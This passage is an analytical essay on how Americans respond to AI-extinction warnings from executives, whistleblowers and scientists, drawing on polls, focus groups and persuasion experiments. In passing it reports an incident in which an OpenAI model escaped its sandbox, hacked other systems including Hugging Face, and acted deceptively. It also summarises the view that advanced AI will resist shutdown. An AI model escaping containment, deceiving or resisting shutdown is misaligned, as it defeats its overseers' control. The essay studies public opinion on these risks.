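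Others see the warnings as a bid for favourable rules. Leading companies have an obvious interest in rules that fix the pace of development. The investor David Sacks told the companies to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic". He argued that if they don't want superintelligence, they can agree not to build it, and that demanding their preferred regulations as a condition looks like blackmail. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the market leaders of asking to bend competition law and called them "a cartel by any other name". The best support for this view is in Amodei's own essay, where he asked governments to require other leading companies to match Anthropic's commitment. He also said that some useful forms of coordination would need government help because they are legally difficult.

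Two facts fit this reading less well. Altman, whose company would also benefit from an exemption to competition law, said there was no need to wait for one. Amodei committed Anthropic to the evaluators immediately, regardless of what governments or competitors did. Gomez, who runs a smaller competitor, also has commercial reasons to oppose rules that the leading companies write.

A warning can also be both sincere and self-serving. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public and Musk's company had raised $20 billion, so both were asking investors to fund faster development while their leaders called for slower development. Marks, writing as an insider, said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and because they fear that less responsible competitors will win. Someone who believes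 that AI may kill everyone, and that their own company is the most careful one, has an honest reason to warn the public, raise billions and race. Amodei (2026) came close to this position in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that his strategy of setting a safety example that competitors feel pressure to copy "works better if you are the leading company", but admitted that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

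This seems the most plausible of the four readings because it explains both the damaging admissions and the fundraising. It also gives listeners a reason to judge Amodei's account of the risk separately from the rules he proposes. They can accept the account and still suspect that the rules would benefit Anthropic.

A sincere warning can still be wrong, however. People who wanted to build AI more safely left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and the company presumably attracts recruits who already share their worry, so its staff may agree with one another partly because of who applied. Marks's remark about senior employees is ambiguous in the same way. People may grow more worried as they learn more, or the company's earliest recruits may have been the most worried to begin with.

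### What a resignation costs

Coxon's resignation was a costly signal, but only to people who knew he had given up his shares. Anthropic's employees must stay for six months before their shares vest, and he left after four, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* points out that most earlier critics who left big AI companies had stayed for years and secured their shares first. Coxon's post drew more than 115 million views, but the detail about the shares emerged about a day later, so many readers must have judged the warning without it.

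Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. At Stanford University on 9 November, the political scientist Robert Reich asked him whether this undermined his credibility. Coxon answered, "I like money, bro. I agree, it's blood money," according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. After several days of ridicule online, he promised to donate the shares' full value to AI safety organisations.

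Coxon's shares in OpenAI arguably made his warning about AI more believable. A shareholder loses money if the public turns against the company, so he was speaking against his own financial interest whenever he criticised OpenAI. But the shares damaged his moral standing, because he stood to profit from something he condemned. Listeners who dislike hypocrisy may not separate his moral standing from the credibility of his warning.

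Coxon's inside knowledge also had limits. He worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, rather than on safety. He said he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of rivals, but he feared where competition would lead. At Stanford he was unsure whether he had been right to quit, since he might have achieved more by staying to do safety research.

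Other safety staff had left AI companies before Coxon. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safety team in February 2026 with a warning that the "world is in peril", and that two key members of an OpenAI safety team quit in 2024. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, reports that Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon, saying that AI companies were underinvesting in safety. Nolan notes that the September case was unusual because current employees endorsed the accusation.

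Employees who stay at AI companies can issue warnings with less personal sacrifice than those who quit. In July, more than 1,300 people at the leading companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). Anthropic employees run little risk by signing a letter that their chief executive has also signed.

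Altman may have sent the costliest signal of the month, if it was a signal at all, when he said that going public in 2026 would be inadvisable for OpenAI, mainly because of growing concerns about AI safety. The postponed share sale could have raised at least $60 billion, according to the Israeli newspaper Globes (*כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'*, 2026), which also raises the possibility that OpenAI had planned the delay anyway. Nolan's article of 9 September, the day after Coxon's post, supports that possibility by reporting that OpenAI's timetable had already slipped towards the following year.

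### The charge of inconsistency

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The same organisation had collected Amodei's signature on the 2023 extinction statement. It now accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

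An accusation of this kind can push listeners in opposite directions. Sacks doubts the motives of a company that warns about AI and keeps building it, and a listener who agrees may conclude that the danger is exaggerated. The statement's organisers conclude from the same conduct that Anthropic is behaving recklessly, which assumes that the danger is real. The statement could therefore lower trust in Amodei while increasing fear of AI, or it could give people the impression that nobody in the field believes what they say. No before-and-after poll has shown which of these happened.

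In a defence published the same month, Amodei argued that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build AI first and because its benefits are great. He wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders can confirm that the evaluators he promised in September had begun work by November, but they can't check the promise to stop, which an insincere executive could make just as easily.

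OpenAI could be accused of the same thing. It paused some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face. But it told reporters that on 28 August, two weeks before Altman endorsed a slower pace, it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

### Believing people one does not trust

In a Politico poll of 13 to 15 September, about half of Americans said that AI leaders who warn of the end of humanity genuinely believe it, 26% said the leaders were marketing their products, and the rest took neither side, according to The Express Tribune. The question measured perceived sincerity, so it does not establish the conclusion in Landymore (2026), *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, that the public "is buying what AI leaders are saying". A person can consider Amodei both sincere and wrong. In the same poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that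 AI destroys humanity, so at least 13% of respondents saw such a risk without describing the leaders as sincere.

Trust is much lower. A Quinnipiac University poll two weeks later found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% trusted them a lot. In the same poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Since 74% and 73% add up to 147%, at least 47% of adults held both views.

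People who distrust AI companies can rationally believe their warnings, just as a smoker who has never trusted a tobacco company can believe it when it admits that cigarettes kill. People who expect AI executives to put profit first also expect them to say that AI is safe, so they find a warning more convincing than a reassurance, unless they think that warnings are profitable too.

Distrust can also cause fear. If the people building a dangerous technology seem greedy or careless, an accident looks more likely. A scandal at an AI company could therefore produce a poll showing both lower trust and greater concern, even if nobody had listened to the warnings. Or people's concern may have come from elsewhere, such as news of the Hugging Face attack, scientists or films, and the executives' words may have added nothing. Quinnipiac's figures are compatible with all of these explanations.

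Leaders who try to reassure the public about AI meet with distrust. On 10 March 2026 the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked 2,716 Americans whether they trusted leaders in government and the technology industry who say that AI will not cause widespread job losses. According to the firm's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, 26% trusted the statement and 67% distrusted it. A promise that AI's economic gains will benefit everyone did slightly better, with 36% trusting it and 56% not.

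In King's College London's British survey, by contrast, nearly six in ten agreed with Amodei's forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. People seem to believe bad news from an executive more readily than good news, but the two surveys were in different countries and asked different questions. The American one also grouped politicians with executives, so respondents may have been thinking mainly of the politicians. Both surveys were about jobs. A fair test would randomly assign half the respondents to read a warning attributed to an executive and the other half to read a reassurance attributed to the same executive.

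Listeners may not all group "AI leaders" in the same way. Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL* (2026) recorded 1,087 American adults answering open-ended questions aloud between 23 March and 3 April. Most had little to say about particular AI companies because they could not tell them apart, so it probably matters little to them whether a warning comes from Anthropic or OpenAI. Musk was the exception, as respondents judged Grok, his company's chatbot, largely by how they already felt about him. His endorsement in September may therefore have helped Amodei with some listeners and hurt him with others.

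The same interviews contain some evidence that a company can earn trust by acting against its own interests. Anthropic had refused to help the US government with domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the government had blacklisted it. Respondents from both parties praised the refusal, and some saw the blacklisting as proof of good character. A 62-year-old Democrat in Ohio said it made her more positive about Anthropic than about any other AI company. These respondents had heard about the dispute and had an opinion on it. They were praising the company's ethics, and their remarks don't show whether they also give more weight to its warnings about extinction.

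### Before and after September

Two pollsters each repeated a question before and after the September warnings. In late September, Quinnipiac found that 53% think AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, which it described as little changed from March. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share who think AI is having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% on 20 September, the highest since the question was first asked in March, according to The Straits Times. A rise that small could be due to chance.

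These polls don't show that the warnings failed, because neither question was about extinction. Quinnipiac asked about daily life, and Reuters/Ipsos asked about the effect AI is having now. A nurse who came to accept Hubinger's 10% estimate in September might still find a chatbot useful for writing up her notes and give the same answers as before.

The earlier polls also don't show what people thought before they had heard any warnings. By the end of March the public had already heard many, including Amodei's January essay and Sharma's resignation. By August it had heard several more, including Anthropic's call to slow or suspend development, Altman's statement that developers might need to slow down voluntarily, and the employees' letter.

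In the same period, OpenAI's disclosures about its agents and local fights over data centers could have raised concern on their own, while President Trump's dismissal of the danger could have lowered it. A flat average may also hide shifts in both directions. If Coxon persuaded one American in twenty and irritated another one in twenty into the opposite view, the average would not have changed.

The Reuters/Ipsos poll could have missed an effect large enough to matter. If the companies' calls for a slowdown had led one in twenty of the 69% of Americans who followed them to start saying that AI harms society, the national figure would have risen by about 3.5 points. That is slightly more than the rise the poll found, but still too small to distinguish from chance. Comparing people who followed the news with people who didn't wouldn't solve the problem, because the two groups already differed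 before September.

### An incident in place of the executives

The most direct evidence on how Americans respond to warnings from executives comes from focus groups that the research firm Engagious held to find an argument for AI safety rules that works across party lines. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, so researchers can see which passages appeal to them and which put them off.

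Engagious thought a script should begin with problems people already worry about, use the credibility this earns to introduce catastrophic risks, and then turn to regulation. In July, the passage on catastrophe gave warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run the companies that supply the technology, as the reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

Between the rounds, the full extent of the Hugging Face attack became public. Engagious removed the three executives from the script and added a simple account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox" (the sealed-off environment for testing it), hacked other systems and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The new passage had what Engagious calls a sizable persuasive effect on conservatives as well as liberals, and dangers that had sounded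 like conjecture in July now seemed plausible.

The argument for regulation turned out not to depend on this. Already in July, participants supported six specific measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe:

- government testing of AI systems for risks
- compulsory reporting of incidents by AI labs
- a "kill switch" for use in a crisis
- tighter export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing
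- more say for citizens over data centers

Conservatives accepted these measures more readily than "more regulation" in general, because they mistrusted bureaucracy. They also worried more than liberals about China. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently, and one woman asked who would regulate the regulators. Engagious also tested an optimistic script arguing against regulation, but it fared badly. Participants did not believe many of its promises about health, food and the economy, which fits Blue Rose's finding that Americans doubt good news about AI.

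The focus groups are weak evidence that an incident persuades people, especially conservatives, better than an executive does. The groups were small, and participants were not randomly assigned to hear one script or the other, so the July and August groups could have differed from the start in how open they were to the argument.

The script also changed in several ways at once. The complaint that AI makes people dumber had done poorly because users did not think it applied to them, and Engagious replaced it with the complaint that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. The new script also acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction, and participants responded by bringing up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Admitting that a claim sounds far-fetched can make a speaker seem more honest, so some of the improvement credited to Hugging Face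 may be due to that admission, or to a stronger opening that made people more willing to listen.

The groups also did not compare one messenger with another. In July participants heard that three famous executives were worried, and in August they heard about an attack carried out by a machine. Conservatives may have rejected the July passage because they distrusted the executives, or because it gave no evidence beyond the executives' opinion. If the second explanation is right, naming three scientists or three Republican senators would have failed as well. A researcher could test this by randomly assigning people to hear the executives' warning, the account of the attack, both or neither, and by adding a version of the warning attributed to other people.

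The account of the attack also needed a credible source. The public learned of it partly because OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped, and few people would suspect that disclosure of being an advertisement. The company's word may therefore have mattered in August as well, as an admission of something that had already happened. The story may also become less persuasive with repetition. Most participants in August were hearing it for the first time, but by late September it had been national news for weeks.

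## Warnings from scientists, authors and other outside critics

The conservatives who were unmoved by Musk, Altman and Amodei in July may have suspected a sales pitch. University scientists, journalists and campaigners have no AI model to sell, so they should be more persuasive than executives if suspicion of motives is the obstacle. They still have interests of their own, since authors sell books and campaigners need donors, but the sums are tiny next to a share offering.

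### A scientist or a journalist

In an experiment on AI's environmental effects, a much narrower harm than extinction, it barely mattered whether information was credited to scientists or to a news article. For *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) registered their hypotheses in advance, randomly divided Americans into five groups and analysed 2,142 sets of answers. One group read nothing. Two groups read that AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050, and the other two read that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland does. Within each pair, the texts were almost identical, but one credited scientists and the other a news article.

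Everyone then rated AI's environmental impact on a scale from −100 to 100. People who had read nothing averaged 8.5, and the messages moved that average by the following number of points:

| Message | Credited to scientists | Credited to a news article |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content moved opinion by 20 to 30 points, while the choice of messenger moved it by about 2 points at most. The messenger had a statistically significant effect on only one of the study's many outcomes, a preference for AI-enabled fridges, and chance can easily produce one such result. Brodeur and colleagues mention an earlier experiment on household heating that had the same result, using four messengers who differed in knowledge and trustworthiness.

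The bad news dealt only with electricity and emissions, but it also lowered people's expectations of what AI will do to humanity in general by 10.5 points. Expectations fell under either name. People apparently let a narrow complaint about AI affect their view of the whole technology, which makes it harder to know what a later rise in concern is about.

The study could still have missed a modest messenger effect. The researchers planned for groups large enough to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Bad news from the scientist raised support for stricter regulation by 7.6 points, compared with an average of 5.4 across both versions. That gap may be a sign of an advantage for scientists, or it may be noise.

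There are better reasons to doubt that the result carries over to extinction. The experiment used opposing messages but very similar messengers, unlike Oppenheimer and *Pravda*. A news article that gives electricity use in terawatt-hours presumably got the number from a researcher, so readers had little reason to distrust it. The experiment also included no executive or anyone else with an obvious stake in the claim. Kumkale and Albarracín's pooled data suggest that naming a distrusted source reduces persuasion more than naming a trusted one increases it. If so, a scientist and a journalist could be equally persuasive, and both much more persuasive than an AI company.

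Claims about extinction are also much harder to check than claims about the electricity that Google searches would need. The text linked to a calculation of the electricity, but nobody can do an equivalent calculation for extinction, and readers who cannot assess the argument have more reason to go by who is making it. The participants were also unusually attentive, because they were paid for their answers and Brodeur and colleagues dropped the fastest 5% and anyone who couldn't say afterwards what the study was about. People scrolling past a headline on a phone may notice little beyond "top scientist warns".

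This suggests that the messenger matters more for warnings about extinction than for warnings about electricity, though another warning from anyone may have little effect now that most Americans have heard several.

### An evening at Harvard

Newcomers to the subject are rarer now, but an event at Harvard University in March 2026 attracted a few. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, and co-author with Eliezer Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the last 13 minutes went to the audience. Before the talk and again afterwards, attendees estimated the probability that AI will cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming companies proceed largely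 unimpeded.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, matched 89 people's answers from before and after the event. The respondents' average risk estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most of them (54) gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. The share who felt very or completely confident in their estimate rose from 17% to 28%.

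| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(The remaining attendee had heard nothing at all.)

One would expect this pattern if people were responding to the arguments, because somebody who has heard them ten times has already taken them into account. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may also have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, such as the idea that language models learn human values from the human writing they train on. But only two people out of ten moved downward, and they rated their own expertise.

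The survey asked about prior familiarity only after the event, so being persuaded may have led people to report low familiarity, rather than low familiarity making them easier to persuade. For example, a woman who came in thinking she knew the subject might well have decided, after Soares astonished her, that she had known only a little. Asking about familiarity before the event would have ruled this out.

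The audience was also far from typical. They had chosen to spend an evening at a talk with an alarming title, and half of them already put the danger at about 50% or higher. Only 89 of roughly 180 attendees completed both surveys, and another 40 answered only the first. If people who were unimpressed were more likely to leave or skip the second survey, the true average rise was smaller. Those who stayed answered the same question again minutes after a speaker had argued for a high answer. The poll's anonymity reduced the pressure to please him but didn't remove it.

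The missing control group matters less here than in the polls taken before and after September. Very little can have happened in the outside world in an hour, so the event almost certainly caused any change. But the event included the arguments, the speaker, the moderator, the Harvard setting and the mood of the room. A second audience hearing the same case from someone else would have shown how much Soares himself contributed.

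Kestin and Soares wrote the study and were also the two men on stage. Soares has a book to promote and a cause to advance, and a finding that his talks work helps with both. Kestin and Soares acknowledge self-selection and social pressure, and the counting is simple enough that biased analysis isn't the main concern. The finding would still be more convincing if someone who wasn't involved in the event repeated the study.

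### Musk, Hawking and a YouTuber

Researchers had already used before-and-after surveys to study extinction warnings when few people had come across any. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes a study by Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of such risks. Georgiadis ran ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Everyone in a survey read or watched the same item and answered the same questions before and after.

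Three of the items were videos: one of Elon Musk, one by the YouTuber PewDiePie and a CNN report with the physicist Stephen Hawking in its headline. The other seven were articles, including a CNBC piece on Hawking, pieces from Vox, Salon and *The Washington Post*, and a Dutch report of a warning by a former Google executive. On average, participants' estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Depending on the item, between 26% and 64% of participants moved AI up their list of likely causes of extinction or added it for the first time.

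Of the ten items, the CNN clip did especially well. Geoffrey Miller, who read the summary, attributed this to Hawking's reputation as a genius who, unlike Musk, wasn't politically divisive. Another reader, Jakub Kraus, watched the clip and found that Hawking was the subject of only about the first 80 seconds. The remaining four and a half minutes were an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker whom Kraus found an excellent speaker. The CNBC article was mostly about Hawking and had unremarkable effects. The CNN clip's success may therefore have been due more to Barrat, whom most participants had probably never heard of, than to Hawking.

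The design makes it hard to separate the effect of the messenger from that of the message, because each messenger came with a different text, length and format. Videos also raised awareness more than articles overall, so a comparison of Musk with Vox is partly a comparison of watching with reading. Georgiadis counted any rise as increased awareness and any fall as no effect, so random changes in people's answers could only push the score up. And when people have just watched a film about killer AI, listing AI among the causes of extinction may show little more than that they paid attention.

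The Observatory repeated the exercise in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven new items. *AI X-risk in the News* concludes that trusted outlets have more effect. Of the participants who read *The Economist*, 52% moved AI up their list, compared with about 30% for two items from Fox News, which fewer participants trusted. The probability estimates fit this conclusion less well. An article by Yudkowsky in *Time* raised the average estimate by 11 points, the most of any item. Another *Time* article, by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy, raised it by about 4, tying with the Fox News article for the smallest increase. The outlet's reputation can't explain the gap between the two *Time* articles. The gap could be due to Yudkowsky's name, his bleaker argument, or chance, since only 50 people read each piece.

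A control group would have removed some of these doubts. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an Oxford master's dissertation that included one. The experiment randomly assigned 1,200 Americans either to read an article about AI risk in one of three tones or to a control group. The share who called the risk of extinction "extremely high" was 2% in the control group and 9% among readers of the most frightening version. So an article can raise concern, at least for a few minutes. The experiment varied the tone and not the messenger, so it doesn't show whether a famous name would have increased the effect.

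### Telling people what scientists agree on

A campaigner who can't find the perfect scientist could cite all of them at once. Climate communicators have done this for years with one sentence, that 97% of climate scientists agree humans are changing the climate. The theory behind it is the gateway belief model, which *The gateway (mis)belief model* traces to Sander van der Linden and colleagues. In this model, opinion changes in a fixed order:

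1. People learn that scientists agree more than they had thought.
2. They become more convinced that the problem is real, and more worried about it.
3. They then become more supportive of public action.

The first step, perceiving that experts agree, leads to the others. It relies on the rule of thumb that experts who agree are probably right, so the reader doesn't need to follow any climate science. Early support for the model came mostly from surveys showing that people who perceive agreement also favour climate policy. *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* then tested the model experimentally.

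*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) reports a much broader experiment, with 10,527 participants. Before reading anything, they estimated on average that about 85% of climate scientists agreed that humans cause climate change. People who were told the figure was 97% then gave estimates 0.47 standard deviations higher than a control group, enough to move a typical person from the 50th to about the 68th percentile. Their own belief that humans cause climate change rose by 0.10 standard deviations, or to the 54th percentile, and their worry by 0.05. Support for public action rose by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

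Sceptics can fairly object that the one large effect shows little more than that people read the message, since many who are told the figure is 97% will say 97% when asked. Their beliefs about the climate, which are what matter, hardly changed. Defenders can answer that including one sentence takes almost no effort and that small shifts add up across millions of readers.

The failure to detect an effect on policy support is also weaker evidence against the model than it looks. At best, about a fifth of the change in perceived agreement carried over into belief (0.10 out of 0.47). If a fifth of that change then carried over into policy support, the final effect would be 0.02 standard deviations. The experiment estimated an effect of this size, which is too small to distinguish from zero even with 7,000 people. Perceived agreement may well influence policy support, but only very slightly.

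Većkalov and colleagues found that right-leaning people and those who distrusted climate scientists corrected their estimates of the scientific consensus more than others did, probably because they had started further from 97%. Theorists of motivated reasoning had expected these groups to reject the message, or even to move the other way. The finding is encouraging, but it concerns only what people think scientists believe, and someone can accept that nearly all climate scientists agree while still thinking they are all wrong.

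### A field without a 97%

AI has no comparable number. The largest body of evidence is a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by AI Impacts. Among the 1,321 who answered one version of its question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The researchers were deeply split. Half gave 5% or less, so the others must have averaged at least 27% to produce that mean.

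A communicator could truthfully report that half of AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, and an opponent could just as truthfully report that half see a 5% chance or less. The 97% figure for climate scientists cannot be reframed this way, because it measures agreement that something is happening. The AI figures measure how likely researchers think a future event is, and a researcher who answers 5% does not expect it to occur.

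The 5% figure is itself disputed. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He argued that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. AI Impacts later defended the survey in its *FAQ*, saying that the invitation didn't mention risk, that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and that researchers who had given the subject little thought produced the same median. The last point is a good answer to the suspicion that worried people were overrepresented, but it doesn't fully answer Dietterich's objection to what the questions suggest to the people who answer them.

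AI Impacts doesn't treat the survey's numbers as reliable forecasts either. It defends them as proof that some people who work on AI are worried, contrary to the common assumption that none are. Someone warning about AI risk can cite the survey to show this without claiming a consensus.

A consensus message corrects people's beliefs about what experts think, so its effect depends on the listener's starting beliefs. Someone who thinks only cranks worry about extinction would learn that the typical researcher gives it a 5% chance, and should become more concerned. Soares's audience at Harvard gave an average estimate of 50.5% before he spoke, so deferring to the researchers would have lowered their estimates. In the September 2026 Politico poll, 37% of Americans called the risk that AI destroys humanity significant or almost certain, and an honest account of the survey of researchers might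 well calm some of them.

The 2023 answers are old by the standards of AI, and AI Impacts had not yet published the results of its 2024 wave when it wrote its defence in October 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports newer answers from a different panel, collected in May and June 2026. The survey asked about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, which is well short of extinction. The median expert put the chance of AI causing one by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

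The panel's forecasts of a smaller disaster look more promising for a consensus message. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, while the public gave 35%. Experts are clearly more worried than the public about this risk, as they are about climate. A message reporting this gap would be accurate and could change minds, but about a much narrower harm than extinction.

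### Why the experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined whether researchers differ only because some haven't yet heard the arguments, in which case the split might close by itself. It surveyed 111 people who had published in machine learning, studied it at graduate level or worked in it. Their answers fell into two clusters. One treats AI as a tool that has no goals of its own and can be switched off. The other treats advanced AI as an agent that will come to resist being switched off and to seek control.

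Many respondents barely knew the ideas behind the second view. For example, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the claim that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to preserve themselves and gain resources. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

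Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. That's possible, but the scepticism may come first, since people who find a danger silly have little reason to read about it. The sample also included researchers from an AI safety fellowship, who know the vocabulary and chose the career because they were worried. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was weak, at 0.23.

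A small experiment within the survey bears on this more directly. Field randomly gave each participant one of four texts:

- an extract by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher and textbook author
- an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy
- a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
- a magazine article on AI misuse that mentioned neither extinction nor superhuman AI

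Opinions hardly changed, whichever text people read. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing, but it did not change their beliefs measurably more than the others. Only 87 people reached the final questions, or about 22 per text, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. Still, this fits the Harvard result, where self-described experts were the hardest to persuade.

Most experts do agree on a weaker claim. In Field's survey, 77% said that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% also called such risks overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents held both opinions. It is therefore defensible to say that most AI experts think catastrophic risk deserves attention, but it is doubtful that saying so would persuade anyone. Većkalov and colleagues tested an extra line saying that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a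 crisis, and it did not increase belief, worry or support for action. They think people may already have known roughly how many experts agreed, or that 88% may not be high enough to impress, in which case 77% would not be either.

### Disagreement in public

Most people never see a survey of researchers, only two experts arguing. The extremes Field gives for the chance of an AI catastrophe are 99%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and effectively zero, from the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun. Viewers of a debate between those two would not learn that the typical researcher in the 2023 survey said 5%.

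In terms of likelihood ratios, a single dissenter can cancel out an equally credible scientist's warning. If the warning raises a listener's belief in the danger from 10% to 31%, hearing the dissenter say there is nothing to fear returns it to 10%. If four equally credible scientists have studied the matter separately and three are worried, the same listener should end up at 64% after hearing all four. But if the listener only watches a debate with one guest from each side, the belief should stay at 10%, because the debate would look the same whether the field was split three to one or evenly.

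Climate research supports this, at least for the first step of the gateway model. *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* cites evidence that even a little perceived dissent among scientists can undermine public support. According to *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, people perceive less agreement among scientists after reading claims from sceptical organisations, seeing news reports that give sceptics disproportionate space, or watching a video about a climate conspiracy. Communicators could correct that largely false impression by citing the true level of agreement, but they can't do the same for AI because scientists really do disagree about it.

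However, disagreement about AI can also worry people. If two engineers inspect a dam and disagree about whether it is likely to burst, few people living below it would feel safe. Some listeners may likewise take a divided field as a reason for caution. Others will take it as a sign that nobody knows, and carry on as before. A listener's reaction probably depends on how they already feel about AI and the people building it.

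Americans who give science the most authority are not the ones most worried about AI. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and grouped them by how far they trust science, defer to scientists and think science benefits society. In the high group, 48% chose one of the two highest ratings for AI's risk to society, compared with 44% in the middle group and 53% in the low group. The high group was also twice as likely as the low group to expect large benefits from AI. The way the groups were defined partly explains these results, since people who think technology does good will tend to think the same of AI. But if scientists' warnings were the main source of concern, the people who listen to scientists most would probably be the most worried.

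Eom and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, yet 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans gave AI one of the two highest risk ratings. Unlike with climate change, the gap in trust did not go along with a wide gap in belief about AI in late 2025.

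## Identity-protective cognition and the tests of it

Dan Kahan, a professor at Yale Law School, proposed the best-known explanation for why the public divides by party on a few scientific questions, such as climate change, but not on most.

Kahan calls the mechanism identity-protective cognition, which means accepting or rejecting evidence according to whether it fits the views that mark membership in one's group. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, describe a chain of steps:

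1. A factual belief, such as the belief that burning fossil fuels warms the planet, comes to mark people as members of one group and not its rival.
2. Being wrong about the fact costs an individual almost nothing, because one person's opinion doesn't change policy.
3. Disagreeing with the group can cost a great deal, including friends' trust and even work.
4. People therefore reason their way to the belief that keeps them in good standing.

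Suppose, using invented figures, that a bad climate policy would cost a voter the equivalent of $1 million over a lifetime, and that the voter has one chance in ten million of changing the decision. A mistaken belief would then cost the voter ten cents on average, and falling out with the neighbours would be worse than losing ten cents. Kahan and colleagues conclude that this way of reasoning is rational for the individual, although a democracy in which everyone does it will struggle to deal with shared dangers.

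Very few beliefs become signs of membership in a group. Americans don't split into opposing sides over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections or whether mobile phone radiation is harmful. Kahan and colleagues argue that on questions like these, people at every level of scientific understanding generally reach views that fit the best evidence.

The assumption that people suffer little from their own mistaken beliefs fits climate policy better than vaccines, although one of Kahan's main experiments was about a vaccine. A voter's mistake about climate policy hardly affects that voter, but a parent who is wrong about a vaccine may put their own child at risk.

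### Four invented professors

The human papillomavirus (HPV) spreads through sex and causes cervical cancer. In 2006 American health officials recommended vaccinating all girls at 11 or 12, and a campaign to make the vaccine compulsory for schoolgirls met fierce opposition. Kahan, Braman and colleagues studied the dispute using a sample of 1,538 American adults in *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?* (2008; final version 2010).

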